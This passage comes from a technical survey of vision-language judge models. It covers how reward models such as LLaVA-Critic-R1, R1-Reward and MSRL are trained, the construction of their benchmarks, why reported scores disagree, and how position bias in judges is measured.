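| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 61.5 | 74.7 |
| ThinkLite-VL | 47.3 | 67.0 |
| ThinkLite-VL, then GRPO on the 40,000 pairs | 59.8 | 70.0 |

LLaVA-Critic-R1 gained 9.4 points on VL-RewardBench and 2.9 on the other benchmark. Training with the format reward alone produced more than a third of the VL-RewardBench gain. That run used no preference labels, so the judge may simply have become better at producing verdicts the scoring program could read.

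SFT on the same pairs hardly changed either score. Supervised training might still produce a good judge. The LLaVA-Critic target described earlier names the winner before giving reasons, so it is poor training for a model that must reason first. Chen, Yao and colleagues' fine-tuning on bare verdicts also raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench, though with more data. Evidence on whether to include an SFT stage before GRPO is mixed, since adding one lowered the VL-RewardBench score and raised the other.

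Judge training also improved the model's own answers to questions. The reported average gain of 5.7 percent over the base model is relative. The average score, which includes the two judging benchmarks, rose 3.1 points, from 54.28 to 57.38. On the other 22 benchmarks, LLaVA-Critic-R1 averages 56.4, against about 53.7 for the base model when told to reason first. The largest gain over that baseline was on MathVision, a set of math problems with pictures, where the score rose from 24.3 to 30.6. The next largest was on MMVP, a test of visual perception, where it rose from 69.7 to 75.6.

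Wang and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains. The model may have learned to reason before answering, or comparing answers with an image may have improved its perception. The run with only a format reward helps separate these explanations. It raised the average on image reasoning from 43.2 to 43.9 and left the average on perception and general visual questions at 57.4, while LLaVA-Critic-R1 reached 45.8 and 60.7. The preference labels therefore added something beyond practice with the format, and the gain on perception fits the second explanation. A run with randomly shuffled labels would be a stronger test, because it would also reward the model for committing to verdicts.

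Judging and answering both improved over about the first 200 training steps. Answering peaked around step 350 and then declined, while judging accuracy fluctuated.

Training a model only to solve problems often made it a worse judge. Wang and colleagues tested four such models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. All four scored below the base model on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, and three scored below it on VL-RewardBench. The exception was MM-Eureka, which scored 53.8 percent on VL-RewardBench. Vision-R1 scored only 29.3 and 35.3 percent on the two benchmarks. Scores this far below 50 percent may reflect ties or unreadable verdicts more than an inability to tell good answers from bad.

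GRPO on the preference pairs restored much of the judging ability that ThinkLite-VL had lost and slightly improved its answers. The reverse order worked less well. When the researchers trained LLaVA-Critic-R1 further on problem solving, its average on the two judging benchmarks fell from 68.1 to 62.9, and its average on the other benchmarks barely changed, from 56.41 to 56.53. A developer who wants one model for both jobs should probably train it on judging last.

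The method also worked on other starting models. Two versions of MiMo-VL, a stronger 7B model, gained 5 to 6 points on VL-RewardBench and 7 to 11 on MM-RLHF-RewardBench. Their average across all tasks rose by less than 2 points, so judging improved much more than answering.

PrefMind trains two copies of Qwen3-VL together on 39,369 preference pairs, to improve both judging and answering. Both copies judge each pair and exchange critiques. Each earns +1 for a verdict that matches the label and −1 for one that does not, with a bonus for judging correctly whichever answer comes first. When both are right, one writes an improved answer and the other compares it with the original. Zou and colleagues report that judging and answering both improved at 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. At 4 and 8 billion, PrefMind had the highest average score for answers among the methods they compared.

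### R1-Reward

Zhang and colleagues also started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to train R1-Reward, but used about five times as much data. They took all of MM-RLHF, a dataset of more than 100,000 pairs labeled by people, and sampled another 100,000 pairs from four public datasets. They put the better answer first in half the pairs and did not allow ties.

The researchers found that reinforcement learning on its own was unstable and gave poor results, so they began with supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4o wrote a rationale and verdict for each pair, with up to three attempts to match the label. One pass through these outputs taught the judge the format and the basic task. For reinforcement learning, they kept only the harder pairs, where GPT-4o needed at least two attempts or failed all three. The judge's reward depended on its verdict and format, with a bonus if the rationale supported a correct verdict.

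This selection reduces the number of unanimous groups or batches, but it probably also concentrates labeling errors. GPT-4o ran at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable token, so a second attempt usually repeats the first. GPT-4o's judgment therefore likely differed from the label consistently on many of the selected pairs. Some of those pairs are hard, and others are mislabeled.

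Zhang and colleagues started with the training algorithm Reinforce++, a relative of PPO that standardizes advantages over a whole batch of rollouts for different prompts. Training collapsed after about 150 steps, when the loss stopped being a valid number and the judge wrote garbled text up to the maximum length. They traced the collapse to two calculations.

The first is the probability ratio ρ. Programs store probabilities as logarithms, so they compute ρ by subtracting the old log-probability from the new one and exponentiating the difference. In the paper's example, a token's log-probability goes from −10 to −0.1, which means that its probability rises from about 0.00005 to 0.90. The difference is 9.9, and

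ρ = e^9.9 ≈ 19,930

If the advantage is −1, the loss for this token is about 19,930, while a typical token has a loss near 1. The usual clipping does not limit this loss, because the minimum selects the unclipped term when the advantage is negative and the ratio is large. If the difference is larger still, the exponential can exceed the largest number the computer can represent. Such large differences are more likely when developers drop the KL penalty and make many updates from the same rollouts. R1-Reward's KL coefficient started at 0.

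To fix this, Zhang and colleagues clip the difference to between log 0.001 and log 1,000 (about −6.9 and +6.9) before exponentiating it, so that ρ cannot exceed 1,000. A loss of 1,000 is still large, but once the difference reaches the limit, small changes in the judge's parameters don't affect the clipped value, so the token no longer contributes to the update.

The other unstable calculation is the division by the standard deviation. A choice between two answers is easy to learn, and late in training nearly every rollout in a batch may be right. Suppose that 255 rollouts earn a reward of 1 and a single one earns 0. Then

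mean = 255 / 256 ≈ 0.996

standard deviation = √(0.996 × 0.004) ≈ 0.0624

advantage of the wrong rollout = (0 − 0.996) / 0.0624 ≈ −16

Each correct rollout gets an advantage of only +0.063, so the one incorrect rollout has as much weight as the other 255 together. If its label is mistaken, half of the total weight in that update comes from the mistake.

To prevent this, the researchers set any advantage above 3 or below −3 to zero. They call this the three-sigma rule, because an advantage of 3 is three standard deviations above the mean. In the example, the filter removes the wrong rollout and keeps the 255 right ones.

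The filter can remove every wrong rollout from a batch, so that the judge learns only from verdicts it already gets right. With rewards of 0 and 1, this happens whenever more than 90 percent of the batch is right, because a wrong rollout's advantage then falls below −3. Training on hard pairs should make such batches less common, and the extra reward terms make the actual cutoff less clear.

GRPO with groups of eight does not have this problem. The most extreme advantage possible in a group of G is √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for eight rollouts, so the filter would never apply. For DeepSeekMath's groups of 64, it is 7.9. Dropping the division by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, would also have worked in the example, since the wrong rollout would get about −1. Zhang and colleagues object that extreme values can then dominate when rewards vary a lot, but their own rewards never exceed 2.

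They compared several designs trained on the same 200,000 pairs. All start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the table gives accuracy on VL-RewardBench in percent.

| Design | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 56.0 | 48.7 | 56.4 |
| Critique, then a score | 62.3 | 59.3 | 60.8 |
| Judge, SFT only | 72.3 | 60.0 | 64.8 |
| R1-Reward without log-ratio clipping | 77.4 | 61.2 | 67.4 |
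| R1-Reward without the advantage filter | 77.5 | 62.4 | 69.0 |
| R1-Reward | 85.7 | 64.8 | 71.9 |

Reinforcement learning raised the SFT judge's accuracy by 7.1 points. Most of the gain came from hallucination, where accuracy rose by 13.4 points, compared with 4.8 on reasoning. The two stability fixes each contributed 3 to 4.5 points. However, the full model also received five more passes through the hard pairs, and the table doesn't include an SFT judge with the same extra training.

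Zhang and colleagues think that the SFT judge beat the first two designs because it sees both answers together, while the others score each answer alone. The scalar result is weak evidence, though, because the scalar model in *BaseReward*, trained on a similar number of pairs, scored 19 points higher on the same benchmark. The gap suggests that the choice of underlying model and the details of training can matter more than the design.

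R1-Reward's training pairs also include some from RLAIF-V and POVID, and their resemblance to VL-RewardBench may have raised its score there. R1-Reward also scored 82.2 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, which the researchers say overlaps minimally with their data. The best earlier model in their comparison scored 71.9 percent. R1-Reward's outputs were about 15 percent shorter than the base model's.

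### MSRL

Pairs with images are scarcer than text-only pairs. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues published MSRL (multi-stage reinforcement learning), which trains a judge mostly on text and introduces images late. The judge can evaluate answers to questions about images and videos, as well as generated images and videos.

| Step | Training data | Source of supervision |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on text | 40,000 text pairs | Existing written rationales |
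| Reinforcement learning on text | 400,000 text pairs | Preference labels |
| Reinforcement learning on captions | 19,442 pairs with captions in place of images and videos | Preference labels |
| Distillation | Images and videos with their captions | Rationales by the caption-trained judge |
| Reinforcement learning on images | 20,038 pairs with the original images and videos | Preference labels |

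All the reinforcement learning used GRPO with groups of eight. The researchers froze the vision encoder and projection network during the text stage. GPT-5 wrote the captions for the next stage, in which the judge also earned a reward of 0.2 for identifying the type of task before assessing the answers.

Distillation trains the judge to work from images instead of captions. The caption-trained judge writes several rationales for a pair of answers, and a program treats the majority verdict as correct. The program discards rationales that disagree with the majority or break the format, then keeps the remaining one with the highest confidence. Supervised training then teaches the judge to produce the caption and this rationale from the image. This step uses no preference labels, so a mistake shared by most of the rationales goes into the training data.

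Wang and colleagues applied MSRL to InternVL3.5-8B and compared the result with a judge trained from the same model on the multimodal pairs. MSRL averaged 75.9 percent over VL-RewardBench's three categories, and the comparison judge averaged 66.6. On Multimodal RewardBench, MSRL scored 80.5 and the comparison judge 76.2. With a 4-billion-parameter model, MSRL gained 9.2 points on VL-RewardBench and 4.6 on Multimodal RewardBench.

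The comparison judge learned to output the label directly, without rationales or reinforcement learning. The full gain of 9.3 points on VL-RewardBench therefore combines several changes. Removing one stage at a time gives a better idea of what mattered:

| Version of MSRL (8B) | VL-RewardBench average |
|---|---|
| Complete | 75.9 |
| Without the caption pairs | 74.3 |
| Without distillation | 73.4 |
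| Without reinforcement learning on images | 72.6 |
| Without the text stage | 68.8 |

Without the text stage, which includes the initial SFT, the judge was only 2.2 points better than the comparison judge, so most of the improvement depends on the text data. There is less support for the paper's claim that the judge clearly degrades without old text pairs in the caption stage. The researchers mixed these pairs in so that the judge would not forget what it had learned. On a captioned version of VL-RewardBench, accuracy was 74.6 percent with no text pairs, 73.8 with equal numbers of text and caption pairs, and 75.5 with four caption pairs for each text pair. These differences are small and don't follow a consistent pattern.

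The judge that saw images during distillation but skipped reinforcement learning on them still beat the comparison judge by 6 points. This suggests that much of what VL-RewardBench measures is skill at comparing texts, which a judge can learn without images. If so, scores on hallucination should have improved least, since they depend most on checking the image. They did in the 8B model, rising from 74.5 to 78.2 percent while scores on general questions rose from 57.2 to 75.4 percent. But in the 4B model, hallucination scores improved most, from 65.4 to 80.5 percent.

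## How accurate trained judges are, and what the benchmarks measure

Researchers compare judges on benchmarks, which are published sets of preference pairs. The four main ones differ in size, subject matter and what makes a label correct.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Source of the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 | Existing labels or GPT-4o's, after checks by graduate students |
| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 | Experts for 2,421 pairs, known answers for the rest |
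| MM-RLHF reward benchmark | about 170 | Human rankings |
| Multimodal RewardBench 2 (MMRB2) | 4,000 | Three annotators, plus known answers for reasoning |

### How the benchmarks are built

VL-RewardBench has 183 pairs on general requests, 749 on hallucination and 318 on reasoning. To find hard pairs on general requests and hallucination, Li and colleagues had four small models judge each candidate pair three times, with the answers in random order. They kept a pair only if each of the four models was wrong in most of its three judgments. For the reasoning pairs, commercial models answered exam and math questions, and the researchers paired answers whose lengths differed by less than 10 percent. GPT-4o drafted each label, and students checked it against the known answer. If both answers were correct, the students preferred the one with more complete reasoning.

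The filter makes these pairs much harder than ordinary ones. On randomly chosen pairs with the same mix of tasks, Gemini models scored above 95 percent, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 67.2 percent on VL-RewardBench. A score on the benchmark therefore doesn't show how often a judge errs in everyday use.

The filter also weakens Li and colleagues' conclusion that judges' main weakness is perception. GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9 percent of the pairs that depended on whether an object was present, while the average error rate on reasoning was 41.8 percent. But only the general and hallucination pairs went through the filter, which would raise the error rates on perception even if perception were not the judges' main weakness.

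*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) covers more subjects. It has 1,200 pairs of short answers to visual questions, 1,096 pairs on math and coding, 1,008 on safety, 654 on general preference, 630 on college-level knowledge and 623 on general correctness. For the general pairs, three annotators judged whether each answer was correct and which was better. For knowledge and math, one model answered each question ten times, and the researchers paired a response that reached the right answer with one that did not. Experts then read the reasoning behind the right answer and rejected about 40 percent of the examples because the reasoning was flawed, which removed many lucky guesses.

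The other labels come from known answers, and a judge can predict some of them without the image. In the 508 pairs on bias, the question might be whether the person in a photograph is rich or poor, and the preferred answer is always "unclear". A judge would therefore score 100 percent by always favoring the noncommittal answer and zero by always favoring a definite one. This probably explains why scores on these pairs vary so widely, from 20.1 percent for LLaVA-1.5-13B to 94.5 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro. In 300 of the coding pairs, the preferred answer is the original source code of a document and the rejected one is a model's attempt to reproduce it. A judge could do well on these by recognizing code that a model wrote.

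The benchmark from *MM-RLHF* (2025) is much smaller and includes some video. Each sample has several ranked answers, which form several pairs. Ordinary accuracy is the share of pairs that a judge gets right, and a stricter measure, Acc+, is the share of samples in which it gets every pair right. Zhang and colleagues report that R1-Reward scored 80.6 percent on accuracy but only 54.3 percent on Acc+. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly higher on accuracy, at 82.4 percent, and much higher on Acc+, at 65.2 percent, because its errors fell in fewer samples. The published percentages fit 170 pairs in 46 samples, so the difference in Acc+ is only five samples. With so few pairs, an accuracy of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

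*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (MMRB2; Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) tests judges of models that produce images as well as text. It has 1,000 pairs of responses for each of four tasks: generating an image, editing an image, generating text and images together, and reasoning about images. Only the reasoning task resembles judging text answers to a question about an image, and some of its responses include sketches.

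For MMRB2's three generation tasks, nine models judged each pair in both orders. Hu and colleagues discarded pairs as easy if at least 90 percent of the verdicts agreed, whether or not those verdicts were right. This also removed pairs on which nearly all the models made the same mistake, whereas VL-RewardBench's filter keeps only pairs that all the filtering models got wrong. A bias that most judges share would therefore tend to lower scores on VL-RewardBench more than on MMRB2.

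Three annotators rated each remaining pair, and the researchers dropped pairs with strong disagreement or no clear preference, which left about half. The annotators agreed on 95.6 percent of the final pairs. That figure is a generous measure of human performance because the researchers had selected the pairs partly for agreement.

For the reasoning task, the preferred response has the correct answer, and all three annotators found no major errors in its reasoning. The rejected response either has a wrong answer or reaches the correct one through reasoning that all three considered seriously flawed.

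### Scores for general models and trained judges

In late 2024, the best general models averaged about 62 percent across VL-RewardBench's three categories. Li and colleagues tested 7-billion-parameter models that had not been trained as judges, and all of them scored below 50 percent. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro led on Multimodal RewardBench with 72 percent.

*You Only Judge Once* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, April 2026) reports results for newer models. The paper's own model, built on Molmo2-4B, is a scalar reward model that reads all the candidate answers at once. The table shows percent accuracy, with R1-Reward's figures taken from the R1-Reward paper.

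| Model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.0 | 64.6 | 71.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6 | 78.2 | 70.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 82.4 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.1 | 79.0 | 78.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.7 | 62.6 | 77.6 |
| R1-Reward | 71.4 | 82.2 | 80.6 |
| Molmo2-4B reward model | 82.2 | 73.2 | 92.4 |

No model leads on all three benchmarks. The Molmo2 model is far ahead on two of them but 9 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro on Multimodal RewardBench. Its lead on VL-RewardBench also seems fragile. When Yang and colleagues compared ways of scoring answers, they tested a Molmo2-4B model that, like the main model, read the answers together. It scored 62.1 percent on VL-RewardBench, 20 points below the main model, but 73.8 percent on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly above it. Something other than the basic design they share must account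 for the gap on VL-RewardBench.

*MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, March 2026) reports scores on MMRB2. Its judge, also called MJ1, was trained from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B with SFT and GRPO.

| Judge | Image generation | Editing | Text and images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 60.0 | 59.5 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
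| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| MJ1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 73.5 | 76.4 | 77.0 |

MJ1's lead over Gemini 3 Pro amounts to about 28 of the 4,000 pairs, which could easily be due to chance, and Gemini 3 Pro did better on reasoning, the task closest to judging text answers. MJ1's improvement over its starting model is much more convincing, at 18.5 points on average and at least 16 on every task. On this benchmark, training made a relatively small model about as accurate as a leading commercial one. Kumar and colleagues chose training data to match the benchmark's subjects, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

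None of the commercial models in these two tables is newer than 2025, and later ones may judge better.

### Why scores from different papers disagree

Papers average their results in different ways. Overall accuracy counts every pair equally, while macro accuracy is the plain mean of the category scores. Suppose a benchmark has 80 pairs on hallucination and 20 on reasoning:

| Judge | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall | Macro |
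|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 65% |
| B | 70% | 80% | 72% | 75% |

Two judges can rank differently by overall accuracy and by macro accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies in each category. On VL-RewardBench, macro accuracy gives each general pair about four times the weight of a hallucination pair, because the general set is small. *InternLM-XComposer2.5-Reward* (2025) reports an overall accuracy of 65.8 percent for both its scalar model and GPT-4o, but a macro accuracy of 70.0 percent for the scalar model and 62.4 percent for GPT-4o. The scalar model was much better on general pairs, with 84.7 percent against 49.1 percent.

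The same GPT-4o verdicts on Multimodal RewardBench can produce three different accuracy figures. Yasunaga and colleagues report 71.5 percent over all 5,211 pairs. Their public release omits 500 pairs about hateful memes for licensing reasons, and accuracy on the remaining 4,711 works out to 72.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues list 70.8 percent, which is the unweighted mean of seven category scores.

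Scores differ more when researchers run the same model themselves. On VL-RewardBench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 52.1 percent in the LLaVA-Critic-R1 paper, where it was prompted to reason first, and 66.7 percent in Yang and colleagues' test. LLaVA-Critic-R1, which is the same model after judge training, scored 61.5 percent in that first paper. Comparing this score with the 66.7 percent from Yang and colleagues would suggest that training had made the judge worse. A trained judge's score is therefore informative mainly when compared with its starting model's score from the same experiment.

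GPT-5's 64.6 percent on Multimodal RewardBench also looks too low, because the smaller GPT-5-Mini scored 71.3 percent on the English version of the benchmark in *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026), though with a different prompt.

Several choices in the test procedure can contribute to such gaps, including the number of verdicts per pair. Li and colleagues take the majority of five verdicts, with the answers in random order. Taking the majority of 15 verdicts raised R1-Reward's overall accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 71.9 to 76.5 percent, while Qwen2-VL-72B did 1.7 points worse with five verdicts than with one.

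A judge's measured accuracy also depends on how the scoring program treats output it can't read. Laskar and colleagues count such output as wrong. LLaVA-Critic-7B followed their output format only 69.3 percent of the time, and its average accuracy was 49.5 percent. If every badly formatted output counted as an error, the judge was right in about 71 percent of the correctly formatted ones. Its low score may therefore reflect its formatting more than its judgment, though the formatting errors would still be a problem for a developer who needs readable verdicts.

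Some published figures are also inconsistent. In Zhang and colleagues' table for VL-RewardBench, LLaVA-Critic's category scores are 54.6, 38.3 and 59.1 percent. Their mean is 50.7, but the table gives a macro accuracy of 44.0. Yang and colleagues also list 44.0, as a score from an earlier paper.

Finally, training data can overlap with the tests. To train R1-Reward, Zhang and colleagues added four public datasets to MM-RLHF, all of which are also sources for VL-RewardBench. Laskar and colleagues trained a judge on a translated version of Multimodal RewardBench itself. This raised its accuracy on their translated version of VL-RewardBench by about 10 points, but Multimodal RewardBench can no longer serve as a fair test of that judge.

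### Accuracy in other languages

All four benchmarks are in English. In April 2026, Laskar and colleagues published MM-JudgeBench, which has more than 60,000 pairs in 25 languages. About half come from VL-RewardBench and the rest from questions about charts. Gemini 3 Pro translated each question and both answers into 24 other languages, while the image stayed the same. The researchers tested 22 models and averaged each model's accuracy over both orders of the answers.

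The table gives percent accuracy on the pairs from VL-RewardBench. The average covers all 25 languages. Kazakh is the only one the study classes as low-resource, meaning that little training text is available.

| Judge | English | Average | Kazakh |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 69.6 | 68.8 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.9 | 62.2 | 58.5 |
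| InternVL-3.5-14B | 62.0 | 58.8 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.2 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 50.1 | 49.5 | 52.5 |

GPT-5 was only about one point less accurate in Kazakh than in English, while several open models were 4 to 10 points less accurate. Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy dropped mainly in Kazakh, and was between 66.4 and 70.5 percent in the other languages. Kazakh was the only low-resource language in the study, so it is hard to say whether accuracy would drop similarly in others.

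The paper illustrates the problem with a photograph of a dog tied to a bench. One answer falsely claims that the bench has an inscription. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejected that answer in English but chose it in French and praised its detail. The example is atypical, though, because the model was slightly more accurate in French (41.7 percent) than in English (40.2 percent).

Some of the losses may come from the translations. When the researchers replaced Gemini 3 Pro with weaker translators, Qwen3-VL-32B's average accuracy fell from 68.8 to 64.4 and then to 58.1 percent. The Qwen3-VL models kept the same ranking, which Laskar and colleagues take as evidence that the differences between languages are real. But poor Kazakh translations could lower every model's score without changing the ranking. The human checks don't rule this out, because no Kazakh speaker checked the Kazakh translations.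 One annotator read about 200 examples after a program had translated them back into English, and a native speaker checked 300 in Bengali.

The chart questions use GPT-5's verdicts as the correct labels. At least two of three human evaluators agreed with the verdict on 93.5 percent of a sample of 300. Qwen3-VL-32B matched GPT-5 on 70.9 percent of the English pairs and 64.7 percent of the Kazakh ones. Because these last two figures measure agreement with GPT-5, a judge that made the same mistakes as GPT-5 would have those mistakes counted as correct.

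### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Accuracy doesn't show why a judge chose the right answer. In MMRB2's reasoning task, some responses contain images and others only text. Hu and colleagues found that judges were 27.7 to 49.3 points more accurate when the correct choice contained images than when it contained only text. Many of the correct verdicts may therefore reflect a bias toward responses with images.

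Suppose the better response has an image in half the pairs and no image in the other half. A judge that is right 80 percent of the time in the first half and 40 percent of the time in the second has an accuracy of 60 percent, the same as a judge that is right 60 percent of the time in both. The first judge would do badly at scoring models that answer only in text.

Judges also agreed with people up to 12 points more often when the two responses came from different models. Such responses may differ more in quality, but a judge may also recognize the style of a stronger model. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change one thing in the input, such as the order of the answers or the image, and check whether the verdict changes.

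## Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of its place in the prompt. To test for it, researchers show the judge the same pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. A judge that wrote "A" the first time should now write "B", because its preferred answer has moved.

### Three measures

The flip rate is the share of pairs for which the judge prefers a different answer when the order of the two answers is swapped. The order gap is the judge's accuracy when the better answer comes first minus its accuracy when that answer comes second. The first-place share is the share of all verdicts that favor the first answer.

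Position bias may not show in a judge's average accuracy. Suppose a judge is right on 80 percent of pairs when the better answer comes first and on 50 percent when it comes second. On a benchmark that uses each order equally often, it scores 65 percent, the same as a judge that is right 65 percent of the time in either order.

This judge's first-place share is also 65 percent, but it matches the accuracy only by coincidence. When the two orders are equally common, the first-place share equals 50 percent plus half the order gap, so either measure determines the other.

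The flip rate can't be calculated from the judge's accuracy in each order. If a judge is right on 80 percent of pairs when the better answer comes first and 50 percent when it comes second, its flip rate could be anywhere from 30 to 70 percent. At 30 percent, the judge picks the first answer in both orders whenever it flips, and it is right in both orders on half the pairs. At 70 percent, it picks the first answer both times on 50 percent of pairs and the second answer both times on 20 percent, so it is right in both orders on only 30 percent. *ParaPairAudioBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges that compare recordings of speech, reports the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders separately from consistency.

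A judge's verdict can also flip by chance when the answers are swapped. A judge that chooses at random will flip on about half of all pairs, even though it has no preference for either position. Researchers can check for this by repeating a prompt with the answers in the same order.

Ties also make the flip rate ambiguous. Suppose a judge prefers the same answer in both orders on 60 of 100 pairs, reverses its preference on 15, calls a tie in only one order on another 15, and calls a tie in both orders on 10. The flip rate is 15 percent if it counts only reversals and 30 percent if it counts every change. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports these quantities separately, along with the share of pairs that produce a stable winner. That share matters because a judge that always calls a tie has a flip rate of zero but never picks a winner.

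### The verdict as content plus a bonus

A simple model shows how the order can change a verdict. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one choice divided by the probability of the other. Let m be the content margin, the log-odds in favor of the better answer if place had no effect, and let b be a bonus for coming first. Then

log-odds of the better answer when it comes first = m + b

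log-odds of the better answer when it comes second = m − b

The function σ converts log-odds into a probability. With a margin of 0.4 and a bonus of 1.0, the better answer wins with probability σ(1.4) ≈ 0.80 when it comes first and σ(−0.6) ≈ 0.35 when it comes second. Without the bonus, it would win with probability 0.60 in either order.

Adding the log-odds from the two orders cancels the bonus:

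(m + b) + (m − b) = 2m

In the example, 1.4 − 0.6 = 0.8. The sum is positive, so the better answer wins.

The bonus cancels only if it is the same in both orders, and it may not be. A long, confident answer might gain more from coming first than a short one does. Suppose the content margin m is still 0.4, but the bonus is 0.5 when the better answer comes first and 1.5 when the worse answer does. The log-odds of the better answer are then 0.9 and −1.1, which add up to −0.2, so the worse answer wins. In general, the sum is 2m plus the first bonus minus the second. The two verdicts alone are not enough to distinguish a difference between the bonuses from a real difference in quality.

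The model also predicts that close pairs should flip most often. If the judge always writes the more probable letter, a constant bonus changes the verdict only when it is larger than the content margin.

### Measurements on text judges

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this kind, fits that prediction. It collected more than 150,000 evaluations from 15 text judges on 22 tasks, with answers from about 40 models, and measured how stable verdicts were across repeats of the same prompt, how stable they were after swapping the answers, and how strongly each judge favored one position. The bias was not due to chance, and it varied considerably between judges and tasks. It depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers and only weakly on the length of the text.

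Newer text judges still flip often. In the study of summaries, four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders, with no ties allowed. The flip rate ranged from 24 percent for GPT-OSS-120b to 53 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Models trained specifically to judge can be just as sensitive. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one such text judge, RRM-7B, ranged from 75.8 to 29.6 percent on an instruction-following test, depending on the order of the answers. The midpoint is 52.7 percent, only slightly above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

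### Measurements on vision-language judges

In another paper called *Judging the Judges*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested small open models as judges of chart captions and answers to questions about charts. They swapped the order of the two responses in each pair and checked whether the judge's decision changed. Among the ten judges that usually followed the required format, the share of decisions that changed ranged from 35.8 percent for Qwen2-VL-7B to 79.2 percent for XGen-MM, a 3.8-billion-parameter model. LLaVA-Critic-7B changed its decision on 39.6 percent of pairs.

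The prompt allowed ties, so a judge that chose at random among the three verdicts would change its decision two thirds of the time when the answers were swapped. XGen-MM changed its decision more often than that, so it must have systematically favored one position. Yet it agreed with the reference verdicts on about 73 percent of pairs. Since only about 21 percent of its decisions stayed the same after the swap, most of this agreement came from verdicts that depended on the order. One possible explanation is that GPT-4o and a larger version of LLaVA-Critic, which supplied the reference verdicts, favored the same position.

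In their later multilingual study, Laskar and colleagues measured how much accuracy changed when they reversed the order of the answers. The table gives averages over 25 languages.

| Judge | Accuracy on VL-RewardBench pairs (%) | Difference between orders, VL-RewardBench (points) | Difference between orders, charts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 68.8 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.2 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
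| Qwen3-VL-4B | 61.9 | 36.4 | 0.9 |
| InternVL-3.5-14B | 58.8 | 5.4 | 2.3 |
| InternVL-3.5-2B | 53.6 | 55.9 | 5.9 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 49.5 | 15.8 | 2.0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41.7 | 40.6 | 3.5 |

The 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL have almost the same average accuracy, but the 4B model is right about 80 percent of the time when the two answers are shown in one order and 44 percent when they are swapped. A developer who saw only the averages would have no reason to prefer the 8B model.

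The small differences on charts are weaker evidence than they seem. Comparing the original order with the reversed order is not the same as comparing pairs with the better answer first and pairs with it second. If q is the share of pairs in which the better answer comes first originally, then

difference between orders = (2q − 1) × order gap

When q is one half, the difference is zero however biased the judge is, because the bias helps on as many pairs as it hurts. For the chart pairs, q may have been close to one half. LLaVA-Critic-7B shows a difference of only 2 points on them, but it changed nearly 40 percent of its decisions in the earlier study, which used chart answers from the same two models.

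The order of answers in the VL-RewardBench pairs cannot have been balanced, because InternVL-3.5-2B shows a difference of 55.9 points on them. An order gap is at most 100 points, so the absolute value of 2q − 1 must be at least 0.559. Qwen3-VL-8B's order gap on these pairs is therefore at most about 4.5 points, and its low figure does reflect a small bias.

The same model is much more biased when it compares generated images. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) tested three judges on HPDv3, a collection of image pairs with human preferences. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 84.5 percent with the images in their original order and 49.9 percent with the order reversed. GPT-5 scored 88.7 and 56.1 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.7 and 61.5 percent. By the formula above, gaps this large mean the original order usually puts the preferred image in the same position. Testing only in that order would therefore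 greatly overestimate the accuracy of all three judges.

*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) also found a strong bias in Qwen3-VL-8B, which chose the first image in 62.5 percent of comparisons between images generated for the same prompt. When both images were among those people had ranked in the best three of nine, swapping their order changed the verdict on 45 percent of pairs. Such images are probably close in quality, which makes flips more likely.

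*AesRM* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often UnifiedReward reversed its preference between two videos. It flipped on 29.9 percent of pairs in a benchmark of video aesthetics and on 10.4 percent in GenAI-Bench, a collection of general human preferences. A judge's flip rate on one set of pairs may therefore not carry over to another. Writing out its reasoning did not make the paper's own judge more consistent. It flipped on 16.4 percent of the aesthetics pairs when it gave only verdicts and on 21.1 percent when it also wrote its reasoning.

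### Causes

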